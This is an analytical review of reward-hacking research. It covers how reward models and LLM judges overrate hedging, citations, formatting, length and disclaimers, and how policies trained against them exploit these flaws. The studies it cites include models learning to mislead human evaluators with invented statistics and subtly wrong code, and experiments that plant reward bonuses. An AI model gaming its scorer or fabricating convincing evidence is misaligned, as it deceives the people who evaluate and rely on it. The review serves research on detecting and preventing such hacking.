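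Deleting hedges and adding emphatic words both make an answer sound more confident, but they affect scores differently. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three LLM judges as reviewers of scientific papers. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered all three judges' scores, as did adding emphatic words to heavily hedged versions. Removing emphatic words from the confident versions clearly affected only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A policy trained on such a judge would gain more from deleting hedges such as "may" than from adding emphatic words such as "undoubtedly".

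A stated confidence level could in principle help a scorer. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence when the answer it had chosen was correct. The correlation ranged from zero to 0.35, so the preferred level was at best a weak indicator of whether the chosen answer was correct.

Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty for hedging without retraining the reward models. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it. The penalty had been as high as 30.6 points, and afterward it lay between −3.6 and 1.8. The same technique did not fix sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they still favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

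A scorer can also reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. Vague claims are harder to mark wrong, so the training penalizes systematic hedging. Longer captions are allowed more hedges, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

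### Fake references

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists authority cues, such as references, among the vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues found when they compared human and LLM judges in 2024. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this weakness has shrunk in the better scorers. One of their examples cites the fictitious *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4) to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Citations misled GPT-3.5-Turbo in 28.2% of cases and Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically as a judge, in 62.5%. For the two newest Skywork reward models, the figure was about 3.5%.

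If those results hold more widely, invented citations may not spread at all under a good general-purpose scorer, however easy they are to write. But this test adds the reference to an answer that is already worse, often visibly so. It can't show whether a reference would change which of two answers of similar quality the scorer prefers, and a policy's samples would usually be similar in quality.

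Some scorers may also include references as an explicit criterion. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) deliberately built a naive preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It favored the output of models with post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) 86% of the time, and a comparison with the number of citations held fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. This shows what a scorer would reward if it counted sources without checking them, but not that any developer trains models against such a scorer. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation for fabricated citations.

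Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that including a citation in a prompt, real or fabricated, raised hallucination rates in the seven models they tested. The models were responding to claims, not grading answers, so the result only suggests that citations might mislead judges too.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the standard older source on formatting, found preferences for lists, emoji and bold text in both human annotations and strong preference models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also cites it for a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

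Newer scorers have lost less of their preference for formatting than of their preference for citations. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, formatting misled the two newest Skywork reward models in 20% to 22% of cases, about six times as often as citations did. This is also the best evidence that some of the credit for formatting is unearned, because a list shouldn't make a worse answer win, even if people favor lists as much as reward models do.

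Very little biased data is enough to give a reward model a format bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used the procedure from *From Lists to Emojis* to add such a bias to clean training data. In 0.7% of the pairs, the label falsely marked an answer in bold as better than the same answer in plain text, and in 1.4% it falsely marked a list as better. Two correction methods brought the reward model's preference for the formatted versions back to near 50%.

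The weakness may also be similar across scorers. *SteerRM* (2026) found that different reward models represent formatting with similar features in their early layers, so one fixed set of features could help correct several models.

An audit can find only the preferences that someone thinks to test. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that four reward models scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clauses than without them, by more than length and tone could explain. The increase was largest for clauses that annoyed at least one human reader. Such a clause takes only a few words to add, but an auditor working from a list of the usual features of chatbot answers would probably not test for it.

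### From the scorer to the policy

All these results describe scorers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature will carry over to a model trained on that reward. *HERALD* (2026), an audit of rewards for retrieving evidence, recommends separating how robust the scorer is, how often training exposes a flaw, and whether the policy learns to exploit it. Counterfactual pairs test only the scorer's robustness.

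Skew is particularly hard to turn into a forecast because it counts preferences without measuring their size. If two answers would otherwise tie, a scorer that adds 0.01 points for a list has the same skew as one that adds a full point. It is more useful to record the change in score for each pair and divide it by the usual variation in scores among the policy's answers to the same question, since GRPO rescales scores.

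The pairs should also come from the policy's own answers. Fein and colleagues found that each reward model slightly favored or disfavored the styles of particular language models, with correlations that averaged about 0.1 in size but sometimes reached 0.2 to 0.4. Even when the pairs start from the policy's answers, double rewriting by a model such as GPT-4o puts both versions in that model's style, so the measured weight may differ from the one the policy would encounter.

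Even when an audit accurately measures the weight a reward model gives a feature, that weight matters only for text the policy might write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports nonsense text that top-ranked reward models scored above GPT-5's answers. Random tokens scored poorly, so finding this text took a deliberate search. An ordinary chatbot policy is so unlikely to write such text that it may never appear in training.

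## Training runs against real reward models: which features moved

A reward model can overrate text that a policy never writes, so audits have to be compared with training runs. The reward models in this section's runs had no deliberately added flaws, so any flaws the policies exploited were already there.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, which, like the newer GRPO, learns from sampled answers. They used three sets of preference data. In the first, people had compared answers to general questions. In the second, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In the third, a language model had written both helpful and deliberately unhelpful replies in conversations.

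Answers became longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin had to come from something other than length.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
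| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On general questions, nearly all the gain came from longer answers, and only about 2% came from other features. The 2% is rough because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. In a run with a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%. On technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, more than half the gain came from other features. A policy might be expected to turn to other features when it can't push the one that is easiest to change much further, but technical questions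 may also just depend more on other things.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, for example, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of its content. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the answers produced after training with this formula about as often as those produced after training with the learned reward model.

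Any preference these judges had for length can't be the whole explanation. On general questions and conversations, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on the formula did, but the judges liked it less. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept out repetitive filler and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty in the conversation setting, answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. So the link between length and quality seems to depend on how the policy makes its answers longer.

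The preference for length was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the label in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models' predictions were uncertain for most training pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is apparently easy for a reward model to learn, as well as for a policy to change.

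These results for length fit the cost hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it. The study groups all other features together, so it can't show whether features that are easier to change rose more than harder ones.

### Answers that convince people

Padding is usually easy to spot, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for changes that people would miss. For a reading task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on general chatbot votes. For a programming task, they approximated human judgment by giving credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

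People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and scorer | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
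| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they could hardly have read it all and must have relied heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have made fewer mistakes. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run their own tests, but they too accepted far more wrong answers after the models' training.

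Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to see. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

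In the reading task, the trained model also supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics that included researchers' names and dates, which made them close to fake citations. An evaluator gave the statistics as a reason to agree. Invented evidence wasn't rare before this training, because the model had already learned to argue by imitating examples. Training made it more convincing. A scorer could catch invented quotations by searching the passage for them, but the trained models also picked out real sentences that misleadingly supported a wrong answer.

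A consistent argument for a wrong answer is harder to produce than a bullet point, but it might still be easier for a small model than finding the right answer in a long passage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The starting policies were therefore able to improve, but training moved them in a different direction because the scorers rewarded something other than correctness. We can't say whether convincing wrong answers were also easier to produce without knowing how often the starting policies gave them and how often they gave correct ones.

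### Stated confidence

Two training runs in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) come closer to isolating the effect of rarity. The researchers studied the confidence ratings that models give when asked how sure they are. The reward model for their Llama3-8B runs gave higher scores to high ratings, even on bad answers. In an ordinary PPO run, none of the 20,480 prompts included the researchers' request for a rating. In a second run with the same reward model, they added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

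Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The paper reports that ordinary training made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the error rose in only 3 of 12 comparisons with the starting model after the ordinary run. It rose in 9 of 12 after the run that asked for ratings.

These counts understate the change in confidence, because training often made the model more accurate too, which reduces an overconfident model's calibration error. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, Llama's average confidence across the 12 comparisons was 94% at the start, 95% after the ordinary run and 99% after the run with ratings. On grade-school math questions that it had to answer without showing its working, the model trained with ratings was right only 10%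 of the time, and its results are consistent with claiming full confidence in every answer.

The reward model was the same in both runs, so its preference for high ratings can't explain why confidence rose so much more in one of them. The likely reason is that the policy in the ordinary run almost never wrote a rating, so training had few ratings to reinforce. An audit of the reward model before either run would have found the same flaw, but to predict the outcome, a developer would also have had to look at the prompts.

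Leng and colleagues tested a correction that makes the reward for confidence depend on the answer's score. It scores the answer without its confidence rating and compares that score with a running average. If the answer is one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it is one point below, the signs reverse. This resembles Spence's condition, except that the signal's reward differs between good and bad answers instead of its cost.

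On one set of commonsense questions, the model trained with this correction had a calibration error of 5%, compared with 21% for the starting model. But its ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a 58% chance of getting a higher rating than a wrong one, compared with 59% for the starting model. Most of the improvement in calibration apparently came from lower ratings for right and wrong answers alike.

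### Weak and strong rubric checkers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, and compared runs that differed in how accurately the checker applied a rubric. The weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical rubric items and 76% of science ones. The strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel took no part in training.

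Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items that the checker had just begun to credit and measured the share of their weight in items that all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Runs with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies showed about the same rise under the weak checker in medicine.

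The share of new credits that are mistaken could rise even if the policy never got better at exploiting the checker, because real improvements run out while mistaken credits continue at a steady rate. But other measurements suggest that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak checker improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong checker, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

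The researchers sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types of failure:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The checker inferred a claim or explanation that the answer never gave.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point.

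The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and barely changed during training. If the policy had learned which type was easiest to trigger, that type should have become more common. The policy could still have exploited a single feature of the text, because the types classify the checker's mistakes, and one easy change to an answer could cause all of them. For example, an answer that touches on many related topics gives a weak checker more chances to make each type of mistake. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak checker and 2.8 times as long under the strong one.

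Under the weak checker, the training score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. The researchers found a better indicator that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

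### What the rubrics rewarded

Reward hacking occurred even with the strong checker. In its medical run, a panel of model judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct.

Longer answers probably explain part of the decline in correctness. The judges had instructions to count false claims, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would get a lower rating. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the items that reward including something also contained more false claims (correlation 0.20), but their proportion of false claims was about the same (−0.01).

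These results could mean only that the policy did what the rubric rewarded. It satisfied more of the heavily weighted items that reward including something, while its success on items that check correctness or forbid something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. To see whether the difficulty of changing a feature also mattered, one can compare the results for each kind of item with its share of the total weight.

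| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 points |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| A list of particular things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
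| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Avoiding something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

The policy didn't respond only to weight. Specific statements had the most weight, but disclaimers, with about a sixth as much, increased nearly three times as much. Rarity doesn't obviously explain this, because the starting policy satisfied the two kinds of item about equally often. Difficulty is a more plausible reason. One stock sentence about consulting a doctor can satisfy disclaimer items on thousands of prompts, but every factual item requires a different fact, which a small model may not have learned. Mentions of a topic also increased more than specific statements, and mentioning a topic is easier than making the right statement about it.

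Style fits this pattern less well. Formatting should be easy to change, and style items carried more weight than disclaimers, yet the share of style items the policy satisfied rose by only 5.7 points. The policy already satisfied over half of them, which left less room for improvement. Some also ask for clear language without jargon, which is harder than adding bullets.

The comparison is suggestive at best. A category's share of the weight depends on how many items it contains, so it doesn't show how much a policy gains from satisfying one disclaimer item compared with one factual item. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setup and describe their analysis of the rubrics as correlational. They also didn't set out to measure the cost of changing a feature. Still, the rubric's weights can account for the broad shift toward including more, though not easily for disclaimers rising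 so much faster than facts.

### When only the final label counts

Training can also make answers much shorter. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts break a policy. The models were supposed to reason through the policy before giving a verdict. When the reward depended on whether the final label was right, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some answers became little more than "True" or "False".

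It isn't obvious why the explanations shrank, since this reward doesn't penalize them. Shorter ones may have led to the right label at least as reliably. The algorithm could also have contributed, because GRPO's original averaging gives each token of a short correct answer more credit than each token of a long one. The researchers changed their normalization to reduce such effects, but they also removed the KL penalty, so nothing kept the explanations near their original length. The study doesn't separate these causes.

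Measured factual errors went down at the same time, but mainly because the models made fewer statements that could be wrong.

Liu and colleagues then added one reward for reaching a target length and another, based on a rubric, for reasoning quality. The table gives F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
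| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With the length reward added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the length and reasoning rewards added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the individual steps aren't reliable. But longer explanations had no measurable benefit for the first model until the scorer also assessed their content. Length rose under the reward models of Singhal and colleagues and fell under this scorer, so the direction of change depends on the scorer, as it does for hedging.

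### When length stops paying

If developers remove the reward for length, a policy could improve its answers, exploit something else or simply earn a lower score. When Singhal and colleagues changed the training procedure, the policy mostly earned a lower score. On general questions, three restrictions kept answers to 120–128 tokens, compared with 230 in the ordinary run. The average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 in the ordinary run, but reached only −0.13 to −0.05 under the restrictions.

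One of these restrictions was the stronger KL penalty. In that run, the reward gained at equal length was 0.03, compared with 0.02 in the ordinary run, so almost nothing replaced the lost gains from length. But this penalty restrains all features at once, which makes substitution harder. Subtracting a length penalty or skipping updates on long answers should target length more directly, but in four of six attempts with these methods, the reward did not rise at all.

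Changing the reward model's data gave a better result in one setting. The researchers balanced the technical preference pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from the 203 it began with, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary run's answers 57% of the time. Something other than length had improved, but the researchers didn't identify it. Balancing didn't work everywhere. On general questions, the new reward model was right about only 53% of pairs, and in conversations its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

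To separate length from quality, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model to produce two scores, one correlated with length and the other not, and used only the second to train the policy. Because their judges might also favor long answers, they compared methods at similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty limited length, but the policy then won less often. A length penalty improved the trade-off between length and win rate, and the two-score model improved it more.

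Both the penalty and the two-score model are based on the assumption that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve to the relationship between the two. Reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token that is right for short answers is therefore too high for long ones. The team retrained the reward model so that its scores were uncorrelated with this curve, and compared policies trained on its choices.

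| Correction, Qwen2.5-7B | Average tokens | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% |
| Two-score reward model | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2% |

These policies learned from a fixed set of answer pairs that the reward model had labeled. They never generated new answers for it to score, so they had little opportunity to find its other flaws. The result shows that the labels had less length bias, but not how well the correction would work in a long GRPO run. The correction may also remove some of the reward that longer answers deserve. The reward model's accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and fell from 81% to 74% where they had preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers for good reasons.

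Under the KL formula from earlier, removing the reward for length doesn't increase the incentive to use any other feature. Bullets would become less common if they had been rising partly because long answers contain more of them.

GRPO's rescaling of scores can change this. Suppose that among the answers to one question, differences in length contribute a standard deviation of 1.0 to the score and differences in bullets contribute 0.6, independently of each other. The combined standard deviation is about 1.17, so an answer of average length with one standard deviation more bullets than average gets a credit of 0.51. If length stops affecting the score, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the same answer gets a credit of 1.0. The scorer's weight on bullets hasn't changed, but training now favors them about twice as strongly. Developers who correct for length under GRPO should check whether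 other flaws, previously too small to matter, begin to grow.

The studies of length corrections mainly compare length and judged quality, so they can't show whether models exploited lists, hedges or citations instead. The closest measurement comes from replacing the weak rubric checker with the strong one. With the weak checker, the trained policy's overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong checker, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The better checker prevented much of the decline, but the policy could still raise its score by including more than readers wanted.

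Leaving out random rubric items at each step probably wouldn't solve this, since disclaimers would still earn the same share of the score on average. Checking citations against their sources wouldn't stop a policy from adding real but unnecessary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the rubric by reweighting its categories, adding items that penalize particular faults, or updating it as the policy changes.

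## Experiments that plant a flaw in the reward

In an ordinary training run, a feature may spread quickly because the policy can change it easily or because the scorer gives more credit for it. Either could explain why disclaimers rose so much faster than factual statements in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by planting a flaw. They choose a feature and add a bonus of known size to the score of every answer that shows it. If several features earn the same bonus but spread at different speeds, the difference must come from the policy or the task, for instance from how often the policy showed each feature at the start.

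### The same bonus for four features

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment with two judges. The clean judge scores an answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other judge only checks for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 points if the answer has it. Both judges use Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

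The researchers planted four features, one per run:

- particular words, mainly "empower" on one dataset and a closing "feel free" on the other
- blessing phrases, meaning polite or reassuring closing remarks
- self-praise, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets every requirement
- a rigid format that divides the whole answer into three marked parts

They used each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, which makes eight runs.

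Because the bonus is 0.5, the average gap between the total score and the clean score is half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where this gap and the feature's share among top-scoring answers each passed its threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result. The ranges in the table come from those twelve pairs, so they don't show how much the onset would vary across repeated runs.

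The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer (clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column shows how often the judge found each feature when the researchers asked the untrained policy for it directly, 300 times per feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Success on request |
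| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 98.67% |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 66% |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 95% |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 95% |
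| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | No hacking | – | 98.67% |
| HealthBench | Rigid format | No hacking | – | 66% |

Two of the eight runs showed no hacking, although the policy could have earned the same 0.5 points per answer as in the others. The blessing phrases became common sooner than any other feature on the medical questions, but they never became common on the instruction-following data. The policy could write them almost every time it was asked to, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely closes an instruction-following answer this way on its own. How easily a policy can produce a feature and how often it does so unprompted are therefore separate factors. Similarly, the confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues studied spread mainly when the prompts asked for them.

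Rarity is only a guess at the explanation, because the researchers don't list how often the untrained policy showed each feature. The absence of format hacking on HealthBench is even harder to interpret, because that format is both difficult to write and probably rare in medical answers. Longer training might also have changed the result in both cases.

How often the policy could produce a feature on request also does not match the order in which the features started in the other runs. The policy produced self-praise in 95% of attempts and the rigid format in only 66%, yet self-praise started later.

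A feature that appeared late in training could still do harm. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7%, while one trained without any bonus scored 33.3%. On HealthBench, the scores were 36.1 and 47.4. These were the largest drops for any planted feature on either dataset.

### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the order of the onsets to the odds ratio. The task reward can also reinforce a feature that tends to appear in good answers, as Soubki and colleagues described, but it counteracts the bonus for a feature that tends to appear in bad ones.

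The two runs with the lowest odds ratios do have the latest onsets. Across the six runs that showed hacking, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Two of the features appear twice, so the evidence is weaker than six separate tests would provide.

The odds ratios look too mild to explain such long delays. If half of the medical answers without self-praise succeed, a ratio of 0.57 implies that about 36% of those with self-praise do. Even if every success scored 1 and every failure 0, self-praise would lower the average score by only about 0.14 points, leaving 0.36 of the 0.5-point bonus. Under the replicator equation, the waiting time is inversely proportional to this net gain, so it would grow by about 40%. But self-praise took nearly seven times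 as long as blessing phrases on the same questions. A difference in starting frequency could easily account for the rest.

The ratio also pools answers to different prompts, but GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A feature could have a low ratio simply because the policy uses it more on hard questions.

Wang and colleagues measured the ratio during the first 60 steps of training, when the bonus was already in force, so it is not a forecast made before training. For blessing phrases on HealthBench, this window closed eight steps before the onset. They also tried other bonus sizes on two of the runs and calculated the ratio over 30 steps as well as 60.

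| Run | Bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio, 60 steps | Odds ratio, 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

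These numbers don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the relationship holds at every bonus size. Over 60 steps, words have the higher ratio at a bonus of 0.5, but format has the higher ratio at 0.3 and 1.0 and still starts far later. Over 30 steps, format has the higher ratio and starts far later at all three sizes. The explanation may still be partly right, since the ratio for self-praise is far from those of the other features, but the odds ratio can't be used to rank features whose values are close together.

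### Spread after onset

The researchers use success on request differently, to explain how fast a feature spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the rigid format, which was the hardest feature for the policy to write.

The format spread slowly at every bonus size tested. The share of answers using it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% with a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5, and 143 steps with a bonus of 1.0. On HealthBench, the share using particular words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus made the words reach 20% sooner, at step 80 instead of step 139, but hardly changed when the format reached 20%, which was step 171 with a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 and step 169 with a bonus of 1.0.

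If difficulty is the obstacle, raising the reward wouldn't help much, which is consistent with the results. But a policy that can produce the format in 66% of attempts has plenty of room to rise above 30%, and one slow run can't establish a rule about difficulty. The near-identical timings could also mean that the format was becoming more common for reasons unrelated to the bonus. A run without the bonus would show whether this happened. Wang and colleagues trained such a control on each dataset but compare it with the other runs only on benchmark scores.

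### Rewarding a single word

A feature's rarity is easier to study when all the features are equally short. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, describes experiments in which the planted feature is one word. The company trained the small model Llama 3.2-1B for 100 steps, with 128 answers per step. The score was a weighted average of a visible part, which rewarded doing the task, and a hidden part, which rewarded including the word.

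To test the effect of rarity, the researchers prompted the model to write a story about an ancient forest. When they rewarded several words at once, the words that best fit such a story spread fastest, as the cost hypothesis predicts. They then rewarded each word in a separate run.

The table compares the results with the logarithmic waiting time derived earlier from the replicator equation and the slower one from the policy-gradient equation. Both predicted times are scaled to match the 11 steps observed for "forgotten". The count column is explained below.

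| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Possible count out of 640 | Steps to reach 50% | Logarithmic prediction | Policy-gradient prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 431 |

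Rarer words took longer in every case. The logarithmic waiting time fits "midnight" but understates the delay for the three rarest words, by a factor of more than three for "Tuesday". The policy-gradient equation overstates the delay by even more. If training rescales scores as GRPO does, that may explain why the actual delays fall between the two predictions, because a lone rewarded answer gets extra credit, which shortens the wait most for rare words.

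The timings show the relationship steepening overall as the frequency falls, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening below about 1%. Each halving of the frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", but about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean".

The frequencies of the rarest words are uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories (five batches of 128), though Prime Intellect doesn't state this. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story. Its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the three rarest words could belong in a different order. Even at 0.004%, the logarithmic prediction for "Tuesday" would be only about 45 steps, so sampling error alone can't explain why that prediction is too low. The policy-gradient prediction is much more sensitive to sampling error.

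Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity makes a hack safe goes beyond the experiment. The policy wrote 12,800 stories in 100 steps, so a word that appears once in 640 stories would turn up about twenty times even if training had no effect. The experiment provides little evidence about features that a policy would be unlikely to produce even once in a run.

Besides frequency, the words differ in how much the rest of the story changed when the policy included them. The policy could fit "copper" into almost any forest story by mentioning a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and few other words changed. To include "Tuesday", it began to write a different kind of story. Mentions of "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. A feature may spread slowly because it requires the rest of the answer to change, as well as because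 it is rare.

### When the rarer feature wins

A feature's frequency is a weaker predictor of how quickly a policy learns to exploit it when researchers compare different policies. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which wrote out a plan before answering. The researchers trained both against a real reward model and added half a standard deviation to the score of any answer containing "absolutely".

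| Training step | Answers with the word, no planning | Answers with the word, planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The planning version started with the word in a third as many answers as the other version but exploited the bonus well before it. Perhaps a policy that plans can learn to give itself one general instruction and apply it to every prompt, which would make the word easier to spread than its frequency suggests. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two versions also learned from different example answers before the run. The starting frequency in one model may therefore be a poor guide to when another model will exploit the same flaw.

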